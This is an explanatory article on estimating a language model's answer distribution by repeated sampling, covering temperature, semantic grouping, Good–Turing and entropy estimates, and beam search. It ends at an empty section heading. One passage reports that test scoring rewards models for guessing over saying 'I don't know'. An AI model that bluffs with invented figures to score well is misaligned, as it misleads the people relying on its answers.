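# Repeated sampling from generative models: estimating the distribution of answers and reading its spread

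## Sampled answers, unfamiliar questions and partly known facts

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material by drawing at random from probabilities it learned from data. The most familiar examples are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their answers are drawn at random, so asking the same question twenty times may produce twenty different replies, the same reply every time, or something in between. The replies give an estimate of the model's distribution of answers, and researchers use the spread of that distribution as evidence of how much the model learned about the question in training.

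Such evidence is useful because a language model's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Any one of these answers would have passed for a fact, but together they make it fairly obvious that the model had no settled answer. It is much less clear whether the spread can also distinguish a question wholly foreign to the model's training from one whose answer the model partly knows.

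### From a prompt to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for its Claude models. Given a prompt, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws the token that marks the end.

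Write *x* for the prompt and *y* for a reply of *n* tokens. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The output distribution is the set of these probabilities, one for every possible reply to one prompt under fixed settings. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) models it as a sampling tree. Each branching point is the text so far, each branch is a possible next token, and a single reply is one path from the root to a tip. Early draws strongly affect the rest of a reply. For example, if a reply about a town's population begins with "12", later draws can only determine how that number continues.

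Temperature flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities before a token is drawn. As Real Python explains, the software divides every logit by the temperature *T* before the softmax step, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to sum to one. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. As the temperature approaches 0, the most likely token is always chosen in theory, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at 0. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico, *The temperature parameter* (2026), shows the effect of temperature on a request for an unconventional cat name. At 0.2, all three replies propose Sir Whiskerflame, and two of them add "von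 Purrington".

Sampling at a low temperature overstates the certainty implied by the model's own probabilities, so a spread measured at a temperature of 0.3 is not comparable with one measured at 1.

Users of the newest commercial models often cannot change the temperature or see token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and any request for token probabilities from calls in which the model reasons before it answers, and the flagship GPT-6 Astra has no mode without reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting a temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, and Real Python reports that Anthropic's interface accepts only the value 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Under these restrictions, an outsider can do little except ask the same question repeatedly to estimate the distribution of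 answers.

What the distribution of answers reflects depends on the model's stage of training. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model by training it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If a phrase is followed by A 70% of the time and by B 30% of the time, a model that gives A probability *q* and B probability 1 − *q* has an average loss of −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*), which is smallest at *q* = 0.7. Pretraining therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text.

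A base model continues text and follows instructions poorly. A post-trained model is the same model after instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good responses, or after reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that score well. (In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores derive from people's rankings of alternative responses.) Training on a score affects the probabilities differently from training on a prediction loss. If a match earns one point in the same 70/30 case, the expected score is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 1, so the best strategy is to answer A every time. Developers do not usually train to that extreme, but Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, note that post-training often collapses a model's distribution over answers onto one dominant answer. Ten identical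 replies from a post-trained model are therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than ten from its base model.

### What a single answer leaves out

A model's answer that a town has 12,400 inhabitants reads the same whether the model would give it in 95 draws out of 100 or in 5.

Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models and found them well aware that a single output can mislead. One complained that an output from model A could also have come from model B, so comparing two models on one reply each is close to worthless. Many of the interviewees routinely drew five to ten replies to get a feel for the range. Reif and colleagues also cite earlier work in which less careful users stopped improving a prompt as soon as the behaviour they wanted appeared once, or gave up on a promising prompt after one failure. Some features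 of a distribution cannot show up in a single reply. For example, language models asked to invent a fictional character return the name "Elara Voss" far more often than expected, although the name appears in no public record or published text before 2023. The name looks newly invented in any one reply, and the repetition only becomes visible after a few dozen.

A user who can read the token probabilities may still need repeated sampling when the answer is free text. Multiplying the probabilities along a reply gives the probability of one string, and an answer can usually be expressed by many strings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, where "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are three strings but one answer. The probability of the answer is the sum of the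 probabilities of all the strings that express it. For a multiple-choice question, where one letter is the whole answer, the user can read that probability directly.

Counting strings rather than meanings can change which answer ranks first. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that wordings such as "computer" and "PC" compete for a fixed total of probability, so a correct answer with several wordings can rank below a wrong one. In a made-up example, a model gives "12,000" a probability of 0.20, "about 12,000" 0.15, "roughly twelve thousand people" 0.10, and "15,000" 0.25. The most likely string is "15,000", but the most likely answer is 12,000, because the probabilities of its three wordings add up to 0.45.

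A single string is even less informative when a model reasons before answering, because the probability of the final answer then depends on the chain of reasoning sampled. A different chain might have led to the same answer or to another. There are too many possible chains and wordings to add up, so the usual method is to sample replies and merge those that mean the same thing, which turns a distribution over outputs into a distribution over answers.

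### Questions outside the training data, and questions at its edge

The term "out-of-distribution" comes from work on classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed classes. According to the survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), it strictly refers to data that belong to none of the classes used in training, such as a photograph of a lorry shown to a network trained only to sort cats from dogs. Networks often classify such inputs with high confidence. The concept is harder to define for language models, because their training text is so vast that it is hard to establish what is missing from it.

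*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the difficulty by using a model small enough to control. The model is trained from scratch on TinyStories alone, a collection of stories generated by GPT-4 that should contain no typing errors. Misspelt words are therefore new to it, and the experimenters can set the size of the shift by choosing what share of the words to misspell. The same test would not work on a commercial chatbot, because its training data contains millions of misspellings.

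A workable definition for large models has to be looser. An out-of-distribution query is a question unlike anything in the model's training, or one about something absent from its training data. That covers two rather different situations, and Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, separate them by the stage of training in which the gap lies:

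- **Outside the pretraining data.** The question has an ordinary form but concerns something the base model never read about. "What is the population of Tavelmoor?", where Tavelmoor is an invented town, is an example. Kang and colleagues say that models tend to respond with plausible falsehoods.
- **Outside the fine-tuning data.** The prompt has a form that the later training never covered, such as a question with its letters scrambled or half a spreadsheet pasted into the middle. Here, by their account, models tend to produce nonsense.

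A scrambled question about Paris belongs only to the second group, because the fact is in the model and the problem is the form of the request. Tidying up the prompt should fix it, but no rewording will help with Tavelmoor. Readers can also spot nonsense more easily than an invented population of 6,200, so the pretraining sense matters more for anyone trying to learn from the spread of answers.

Even so, only the particular town, Tavelmoor, is unfamiliar to the model. A large model's training data includes the populations of many towns, questions of this form are very common, and the ending "-moor" suggests a place in England.

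A poorly known query is one on which training gave the model some information, but too little to determine the answer. A fact can appear in the training data and still be, in practice, nearly as unavailable to the model as one that never appeared. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn. A base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the fraction of them that appear exactly once in training. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, we should expect false answers to at least a fifth of birthday questions.

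The difference between the two classes is therefore a matter of degree, at least for things that exist. Kang and colleagues in effect treat it that way. To grade trivia questions by unfamiliarity, they showed the base model a few worked examples, sampled 12 responses to each question and counted the wrong ones. If all 12 are wrong, the question might concern something absent from the training data or something that appeared there twice but was not retained, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the count. The method also requires knowing the right answer in advance.

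### Six questions

Two more terms help sort actual questions. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more knowledge would remove. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with full knowledge, because the outcome is random or several answers are right.

| Question | Class | Main source of uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The population of Paris | Neither; well known | Very little |
| The population of a small town that a handful of web pages mention | Poorly known | Epistemic |
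| The population of Tavelmoor, an invented town | Out-of-distribution, by the pretraining sense | Epistemic; there is no true figure to find |
| The winner of a tournament held after the model's training data end | Out-of-distribution, by the pretraining sense | Epistemic, once the tournament is over |
| The result of rolling a fair die | Neither | Aleatoric: chance |
| The population of Georgia | Neither | Aleatoric: two right answers |

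The World Cup question fits its class least well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model's knowledge ends on April 30, 2026, so it cannot include the result of the men's football World Cup that summer. It does include the teams, their records and earlier tournaments. A model that spreads its answers over four or five strong sides is therefore responding reasonably, and its spread is based on relevant knowledge, unlike that of the Tavelmoor figures. The question is out-of-distribution by definition, but the model's answers may well resemble those it gives about a poorly known fact.

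Even a model with complete information about the die should give each face a probability of one sixth, so a wide spread of answers is correct here and doesn't indicate missing information. Real models may not produce that spread. In one set of tests in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model was given target distributions to answer from and called 200 times for each, at a temperature of 1. For every target that called for a mixture of answers, the model gave the same answer in more than 94% of calls.

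Georgia is both a country of under four million people and an American state of about eleven million. When asked for Georgia's population, a model that had learned both figures accurately could answer with either, and its samples would form two tight clusters far apart. Someone who looked only at the overall spread might conclude that the model had learned neither figure.

### The rule under test

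A common rule for reading repeated answers is that scattered answers suggest an out-of-distribution query, while a smooth peak suggests partial knowledge. The intuition is reasonable. Suppose a model is asked for a figure about a town, such as its population. If it learned nothing about the town in training, nothing ties its answers to any particular number. If it learned roughly what the number is, its answers should cluster around that estimate and become less frequent on either side.

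The birthday example partly fits the first half of the rule. Three attempts gave three different dates, two of them within three weeks of each other and the third more than five months earlier. But three draws are too few to establish whether Kalai's birthday was missing from DeepSeek-V3's training data or merely rare in it. Another test by Kalai and colleagues fits the rule badly. They asked the same model how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten independent trials it answered 2 or 3. Under the rule, such a narrow range of neighbouring values indicates partial knowledge, but the right answer, 1, lies outside it. The rule could also mislead if a model answers questions about any unknown town from the same default distribution, and that distribution has a clear peak.

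The distinction matters because the two cases call for different actions. Suppose the small town's true population is 8,400 and most of a model's answers fall between 7,000 and 10,000. Someone deciding how many leaflets to print can use an estimate of about 8,500, give or take 1,500, which is rough but gives some information about the town. The mean and standard deviation of the answers for Tavelmoor are just as easy to compute, but the resulting error bar gives no information about the place. The user should discard that figure or look the place up.

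Relying on the model to point out the difference between a usable estimate and an invented number is risky. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so training for good scores favours guessing over admitting ignorance. Whoever reads the samples therefore has to judge, and one mistake does more harm than the other. Treating a usable estimate as unfounded wastes a search, which takes little effort now that models such as GPT-6 Astra can run one themselves. Treating an invented number as a usable estimate puts it into somebody's plans with a margin of error that makes it look more trustworthy than the number alone would.

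## Estimating the distribution of answers from repeated samples

Reading five or ten replies, as many of Reif and colleagues' interviewees did, gives a sense of the range of a model's answers. Estimating the probabilities of those answers, with error bars, requires a fixed procedure and a rule for deciding which replies count as the same answer.

### The procedure

A Monte Carlo estimate is an estimate of a probability or other quantity computed from repeated random draws. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, build a general method for characterising a model's behaviour on such estimates. Both work in Spanish finance, and they wrote it with risk managers in mind. Adapted to a single question, the procedure has four steps:

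1. Fix the model version, the exact prompt and every setting, including temperature and any level of reasoning effort, and write them down.
2. Send the prompt *n* times, each time in a new session with no earlier messages and with memory switched off.
3. Map each reply to an answer, so that replies with the same meaning fall together.
4. Count the replies for each answer and divide by *n*.

Separate sessions matter because a model's next-token probabilities depend on everything already in the conversation. If a user asks the same question ten times in one chat, the earlier replies affect the later ones, and the counts no longer estimate a single distribution. Garcia-Lorite and Merino admit that even with separate sessions, an outsider cannot verify that draws from a closed commercial model are independent.

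Every sample has to use exactly the same prompt. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked gemini-3.1-flash-lite, a small Google model, "What is the best music album ever?" and got ranked lists of four to seven albums, with *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* ranked highest overall. When they asked for one album and no explanation, the model named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 45 of 50 draws at a temperature of 0.8, although that album had usually ranked third or fourth in the lists. The two prompts have different distributions, and neither is a better measure of the model's opinion.

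The layout of a prompt can also affect the distribution of answers. In another test, the experimenters told the model in one message that the user was Nigerian and asked the question in a second, and the model named several albums across repeated draws. When they combined the two messages into one, it named the same album in all 300 draws.

### From replies to answers

Nakkiran and colleagues define the third step as a function *B*, which takes a prompt *x* and a reply *y* and returns one of a finite set of answers. The probability of an answer *k* is then the total probability of all the strings that *B* assigns to it:

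$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{y \,:\, B(x,y)=k} p(y \mid x)$$

These values of *P* make up the answer distribution. Sampling estimates them without the sum. A random draw lands on each string with that string's own probability, so it lands on answer *k* with probability *P*(*k* | *x*), and the fraction of draws that do so is an unbiased estimate:

$$\hat P(k \mid x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[B(x,y_i)=k]$$

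The symbol **1** equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. Park and Cho note in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (NeurIPS 2025) that the first work on semantic entropy used a biased alternative, which added up the probabilities of the strings in each group. In practice, such a sum can include only the strings that were drawn, so it misses every other wording.

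The function needs both the prompt and the reply because whether two replies count as the same answer depends on the question. For example, "1994" and "the nineties" count as the same answer to "In which decade?" but not to "In which year?"

Merging replies that give the same answer in different words can greatly reduce the number of distinct answers. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked for a 20-word reply naming the best album, sometimes with a reason, each set of 50 replies contained between 23 and 50 different wordings, but only one to seven different albums after merging.

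String matching is the least computationally demanding way to implement *B*. For mathematics problems, Nakkiran and colleagues extract the final answer with a text pattern, standardise its case, spacing and notation, and treat identical results as one answer. This works well when the prompt asks for a number or a single word, but in free text it counts paraphrases as different answers. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups outputs by their form when estimating how much of a model's possible output has not yet been sampled, so its estimates of novelty are upper bounds.

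An entailment model is a smaller network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Park and Cho run one on pairs of replies and put two replies in the same group if each follows from the other. The test has to run both ways because "She was born in Lyon" implies "She was born in France", but not the reverse, and the two are different answers. Fifty replies make 1,225 pairs, so comparing them all takes a lot of computation. Park and Cho also concede that entailment scores are noisy and that real text often fits several groups.

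A second language model can handle the widest range of replies. Nakkiran and colleagues prompt Qwen3-14B-Instruct, an openly available model, to reduce each full-sentence reply to a short answer and then to judge whether two short answers match, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" count as the same answer. However, the second model also makes mistakes, and a different model might produce different counts. A sensible default is to ask for short answers and match strings where the question allows it, use a second model elsewhere, and check some of its merges by hand.

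Garcia-Lorite and Merino mapped replies to answers by hand, but their result still depended on which part of each reply they took as the answer. They gave the model a borrower with an annual income of €60,000 and debt payments of €24,000 a year, along with rules that make this a medium risk. One version of the prompt asked for the classification first, then an explanation. In some replies, the model began with "High risk", calculated the ratio of 40%, and then corrected its classification to medium. The model is therefore sometimes wrong if *B* uses only the first line, but right every time if *B* uses the whole reply.

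Numerical answers need a tolerance. Someone who asks for a town's population has to decide whether 12,400 and "about 12,000" count as the same answer, and should do so before looking at the replies, because the choice affects every later count. The raw numbers are also worth keeping, since merging answers loses the distances between them.

Generated images also have to be grouped before they are counted, because two of them almost never match pixel for pixel. One option is to run an image classifier on every sample and count the labels. Another is to compute an embedding of each picture, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures, and group the pictures whose lists are close together. The categories have to suit the question. One of Reif and colleagues' interviewees wondered whether a request for a picture of a man always produces a white man with short hair, and a classifier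 that labels every picture "man" would not help answer that.

Errors in the mapping distort the shares, and taking more samples doesn't correct them. Suppose 90% of a model's pictures show short hair, and the classifier mislabels 10% of those pictures and 10% of the rest. The expected share labeled as short hair is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, whether the sample contains a hundred pictures or a hundred thousand. Using a second language model to judge text can distort the counts in the same way.

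Refusals and replies of "I don't know" should form a class of their own. Suppose 30 of 50 replies contain no figure and 18 of the other 20 give 12,400. The top answer's share is 0.90 among the replies that contain an answer and 0.36 among all replies. Dropping the non-answers without mentioning them overstates the model's confidence, so it is best to report both shares.

Kalai and colleagues likewise treat abstention separately when they estimate the probability of answers not yet drawn, because an "I don't know" that appears only once is not evidence that other answers remain undrawn. If the model abstains with probability *a*, the chance that *n* draws contain no abstention is (1 − *a*)ⁿ, which is about 8% when *a* is 5% and *n* is 50.

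### Fifty samples, worked through

Suppose 50 draws produce ten distinct answers, with A appearing 35 times, B 7 times, and the other eight once each.

The top-answer share, which is the fraction of samples that give the most frequent answer, is 35/50 = 0.70. Its standard error measures how far a share from 50 draws typically falls from the model's actual probability:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{50}} \approx 0.065$$

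The 95% interval, two standard errors either side of the estimate, is roughly 0.57 to 0.83. We can therefore safely conclude that A is the model's most likely answer, but not that its probability is 0.70 rather than 0.60.

The standard error formula fails when an answer appears in all of the replies or none of them. If all 50 replies agreed, the standard error would be zero, wrongly implying that no other answer was possible. For an answer that never appeared, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper limit on its probability. An answer with probability *p* fails to appear in *n* draws with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the correct answer never appeared in 50 replies, the model might still give it a probability of up to about 3/50, or 6%.

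This limit applies to one answer named in advance. The combined probability of all the answers that have not appeared can be much larger. The Good–Turing method estimates it as the fraction of draws whose answer occurred exactly once. Here that is 8/50 = 0.16, so the next reply has about a one-in-six chance of being a new answer. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing devised the method while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

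A short derivation is available all the same. In *n* + 1 draws, an answer with probability *p* occurs exactly once with probability (*n* + 1)*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ: one of the *n* + 1 draws hits it and the other *n* miss. Write *K*₁ for the number of answers that occur exactly once. Adding over all answers and dividing by *n* + 1 gives the identity that *Forking* (2026) states for the continuations of a text:

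$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[K_1(n+1)]}{n+1} = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^n$$

The right-hand side is the expected total probability of the answers still missing after *n* draws, because it sums each answer's probability times the chance that all *n* draws missed it. The match is off by one draw, so 8/50 strictly estimates the unseen probability after 49 draws. This makes little difference here, but with a single draw the estimate is always 1, whatever the model.

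In simulations with one uniform and one geometric distribution, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the Good–Turing estimate stayed close to the true unseen probability and that its variance fell as the number of draws increased. The estimate is still rough for a single prompt. A count of 8 has a standard deviation of about √8, or 2.8, so the estimate of 0.16 has a standard error of nearly 0.06. Guarantees that hold for every possible distribution are even looser. One part of the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues cite limits how far the unseen probability can be from its average, and that limit is about 0.30 at 50 draws and 95% confidence.

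Entropy summarises the whole distribution in one number, which is zero when every reply agrees and grows as the replies spread out. Computed over meanings, it is called semantic entropy and is widely used to flag likely errors. The plug-in estimate simply puts the observed shares into the formula:

$$\hat H = -\sum_k \hat p_k \ln \hat p_k = 0.250 + 0.275 + 0.626 \approx 1.15 \text{ nats}$$

The three terms come from A, B and the eight single answers combined. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats. Garcia-Lorite and Merino use base-2 logarithms, which give entropy in bits, and the same samples have an entropy of 1.66 bits. Raising *e* to the power 1.15 gives 3.2, so the samples are about as spread out as three equally likely answers.

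The plug-in estimate of entropy is too low on average. Answers that never appeared contribute nothing to it, and chance variation in a small sample makes the distribution look more uneven than it is. The estimate is always zero for one draw and cannot exceed ln *n* for *n* draws, which is 1.61 for five. The Miller–Madow correction corrects for the leading term of the bias by adding (*K* − 1)/(2*n*), where *K* is the number of answers. With the ten observed answers, it adds 9/100 = 0.09 and raises the estimate to 1.24.

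Even that estimate is probably too low, because *K* should be the true number of answers and the sample shows only some of them. The eight answers that appeared only once are a sign of a long tail. Eight draws from eight equally likely rare answers would all differ only about once in 400 tries, while eight draws from 100 such answers would all differ three times in four. If 100 equally likely rare answers shared a probability of 0.16, the true entropy would be 1.56 nats, well above both estimates.

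Experiments on language models agree with the theory. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the plug-in estimate of semantic entropy is too low. Garcia-Lorite and Merino's figures show what looks like the same bias. After a message saying the user disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon*, 50 draws at a temperature of 2.0 produced seven albums and an entropy of 1.74 bits, and 300 draws produced eleven albums and 1.85 bits. The Miller–Madow correction, converted to bits, would have raised the 50-draw estimate to about 1.83. With only one pair of runs, such a close match could be luck, but we would expect the estimate to rise with more draws.

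### How many samples to draw

The number of samples needed depends on what the user wants to know. The table gives the standard error for a share of one half, where the error is largest. It also gives the 95% upper limit on the probability of an answer that never appeared, computed exactly instead of by the rule of three.

| Samples | Standard error of a share near 0.5 | Upper limit for an answer never seen |
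| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. Five replies can be enough to show that a model has no settled answer, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai. But five identical replies don't establish that the answer is settled, because a model that gives another answer 45% of the time could still produce them.

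Research papers often use few draws per question because they average over many questions, and errors on individual questions largely cancel in the average. Park and Cho use 16 draws on each of several hundred questions, and Nakkiran and colleagues take 50 draws on each of up to 10,000 questions per dataset. Someone who cares about a single question can't average across questions and should probably take at least 50 draws.

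Garcia-Lorite and Merino tested the effect of sample size with a bootstrap, resampling data they had already collected. They took 300 replies as a reference, drew 1,000 samples of each smaller size from them, and measured how much each differed from the reference. The difference shrank as sample size increased, and it was larger for the prompt with eleven albums than for the one with two. They conclude that no single sample size suits every case.

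Comparing two prompts takes more draws than describing one, because both estimated shares have sampling error. In their main experiments, Garcia-Lorite and Merino drew 50 replies per condition and recorded a change whenever the leading album's share moved by more than 0.06. For two shares near 0.85, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07. Some of the smaller shifts they label as weakened or reinforced, such as a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 when the user was Spanish, may therefore be due to chance. The larger shifts are not in doubt. At the same temperature, mentioning a liking for the Kinks cut the share of *The Dark Side of the Moon* from 0.90 to a few per cent at most.

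### What the settings change

Every estimate describes the model under one set of sampling settings. Estimating the model's own probabilities requires sampling at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens.

A lower temperature narrows the distribution, and it can also change which answer is most likely, because it favours an answer with one dominant wording. In the made-up example, three wordings of 12,000 have a combined probability of 0.45, and "15,000" has a probability of 0.25. Suppose for simplicity that each wording is a single draw. At a temperature of 0.25, "15,000" becomes nearly twice as likely as the three wordings together.

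Top-p truncation removes unlikely tokens. At each step, the software keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value, often 0.9 or 0.95, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With a value of 0.9, next-token probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.67, 0.33 and 0, so any answer that needs the third token is impossible. Fewer answers appear exactly once, which lowers the Good–Turing estimate even though the model's own probabilities have not changed. Setting top-p to 1 avoids this truncation when the goal is to study rare answers.

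When a model reasons before it answers, often out of the user's sight, the chain of reasoning is itself a random draw. Writing *r* for the chain:

$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, P(k \mid x, r)$$

Each new call samples a new chain of reasoning, so counting final answers across separate calls estimates the distribution of answers over all chains. Sampling many endings from one saved chain doesn't, because the answer is often nearly fixed by the end of a chain. Turning reasoning on or off, or changing the level of effort, also changes the distribution, so samples from different settings should be counted separately.

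OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the temperature for their newest models, but Google's interface still let users set it for at least one model in October 2026. Garcia-Lorite and Merino ran gemini-3.1-flash-lite at 0.8, 1.3 and 2.0. In their baseline test, the top album's share fell from 0.90 to 0.88 to 0.82 as the temperature rose, and only two albums appeared even at 2.0. Users who run openly available models themselves can choose any temperature.

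A temperature locked at 1.0 does little harm to an estimate of the answer distribution, since the samples should be drawn at 1.0 anyway. However, the user cannot check how the answers change at other temperatures.

### Getting more from fewer samples

Fifty calls per question become expensive when there are thousands of questions, so researchers have looked for ways to use fewer. Most judge success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A method can do well on this measure and still give poor estimates of the probabilities of the answers.

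*Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to avoid searching for the temperature that best detects errors. That search takes many extra draws for each combination of model and question set, and the best temperature varied widely in the paper's tests. For Falcon-40B it was 0.6 on trivia questions and 0.3 on arithmetic problems, while for a smaller Falcon model it was 1.0 on the trivia. The proposed method instead draws five replies, each at a different temperature, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 1.0.

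Across four models and four sets of questions, drawing each sample at a different temperature scored on average 3.77% below the best single temperature chosen in hindsight. A single temperature that had done well on other models and questions scored 5.34% below, and a random one 5.85% below. The gain is modest, and five draws from five different distributions do not estimate any one of them. The method also cannot be used where the user cannot change the temperature.

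Beam search finds replies systematically rather than drawing them at random. At each step it keeps the *M* most probable partial replies and extends them, so it ends with *M* different replies and their probabilities. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, used it because random draws produce duplicates. For answers of two to four tokens, 30–50% of the replies in a set of ten random draws repeated an earlier one. The researchers weight each beam reply by its probability, rescaled so that the weights sum to one, to measure how much the alternatives differ in meaning from the answer the model gave.

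Fadeeva and colleagues also prove when this is bound to be more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error of an average over *M* random draws is at most 1/(2√*M*). Beam search has no random error, but it misses the probability outside its *M* replies. If the replies it finds cover a total probability *m*, its error is at most 1 − *m*. Beam search therefore wins whenever

$$m > 1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{M}}$$

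For ten replies, the threshold is 0.842. Only 22.7% of 2,000 trivia questions met it with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, but about 41% of those with the shortest answers did. The condition is stricter than necessary because it assumes the worst case for the replies that beam search misses.

Averaged over six datasets, beam search matched or beat random draws in all 30 combinations of six models and five measures. The score was a ratio on which 0 means no better than discarding answers at random and 1 means discarding the worst answers first. Beam search raised the simplest measure's score from 0.505 to 0.543 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.477 to 0.478 for the base version of Qwen 3 8B. The advantage disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more, where random draws repeat less often.

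Beam search needs the model's token probabilities, so it cannot be used with closed models that withhold them. Users who can only count replies need the duplicates, because an answer's share of the draws estimates its probability. If 35 of 50 draws return A, the estimate for A is 0.70.

Park and Cho still sample at random but make each reply differ more from earlier ones. While the model writes a reply, their software lowers the score of any token that would make the reply resemble the most similar earlier one. The replies then cover more meanings than ordinary draws would, but their frequencies no longer match the original model's distribution. To correct this, they weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. These weights, rescaled to sum to one, replace the equal weights of 1/*n* in the estimate.

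With 16 draws per question, this raised AUROC on trivia from 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama 3 8B-Instruct and from 0.66 to 0.82 for OPT-6.7B, an older base model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the Llama model's AUROC rose only from 0.88 to 0.89. The method needs token probabilities and must draw samples one at a time. The weights also reduce precision. Park and Cho report an effective sample size above 0.4 of the nominal one, so at the lower end 16 weighted draws give about as much information as six or seven ordinary ones. Wider coverage of meanings evidently made up for this in most of their tests.

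Better statistics can also reduce the number of draws needed. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) estimate semantic entropy with Bayesian methods, which combine the sample with prior expectations, and they give harder questions more draws. Their method detected errors as well as the standard method with 59% of the samples. Their estimate is of some use even after one draw, when the plug-in entropy is always zero, but nearly all the information then comes from the prior expectations, so the result depends on how well those suit the question.

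McCabe and colleagues estimate how many distinct meanings the model could produce, including those not yet sampled, and correct the entropy estimate for the probability of the missing meanings. This made the entropy estimates more accurate in their tests. The number of meanings alone flagged wrong answers about as well as, or better than, many methods that are more elaborate. It is also easy to understand, since a model that might give more distinct answers is probably less reliable.

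Ecologists have long estimated the number of unseen species in the same way, from the number of species seen once and the number seen twice. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* applies one of their formulas, Chao1, to model outputs. The formula adds *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number of answers observed, where *f*₁ answers occurred once and *f*₂ occurred twice. In the worked example, no answer occurred twice, so the formula would divide by zero. A common variant adds *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/(2(*f*₂ + 1)), which is 28 here, for an estimated total of 38 possible answers.

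*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related but more elaborate formula to estimate how many theorems a model could produce but has not yet produced. The formula also uses the number of items seen three times, four times and so on up to a chosen limit, which makes the estimate more stable. All such estimates depend heavily on step 3 of the procedure. If the mapping fails to merge even a few paraphrases, each one is counted as a rare answer, and the estimated number of unseen answers rises sharply.

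### Sampling error and the model's own error

Everything so far concerns sampling error, the gap between the observed shares and the model's actual probabilities. More draws can make this error as small as needed. After 50,000 draws, the standard error of a share of 0.70 is 0.002.

More draws don't reduce the model's own error, which is the gap between its probabilities and the facts. Fadeeva and colleagues illustrate their paper with a model asked for the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The answer is Melbourne, but the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.90. Fifty draws would return Canberra about 45 times, and the estimated probability would have a standard error of 0.04. Five thousand draws would cut the standard error to 0.004, but the most common answer would still be Canberra.

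A narrow error bar around the share of a model's top answer is easy to misread. If 4,500 of 5,000 samples give the same answer, the narrow error bar means that the experimenter has precisely measured how often the model gives that answer. How often answers with a share of 0.90 are correct is a question of calibration, which can be measured only by testing the model on questions with known answers.

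## Measuring the spread and shape of the answers

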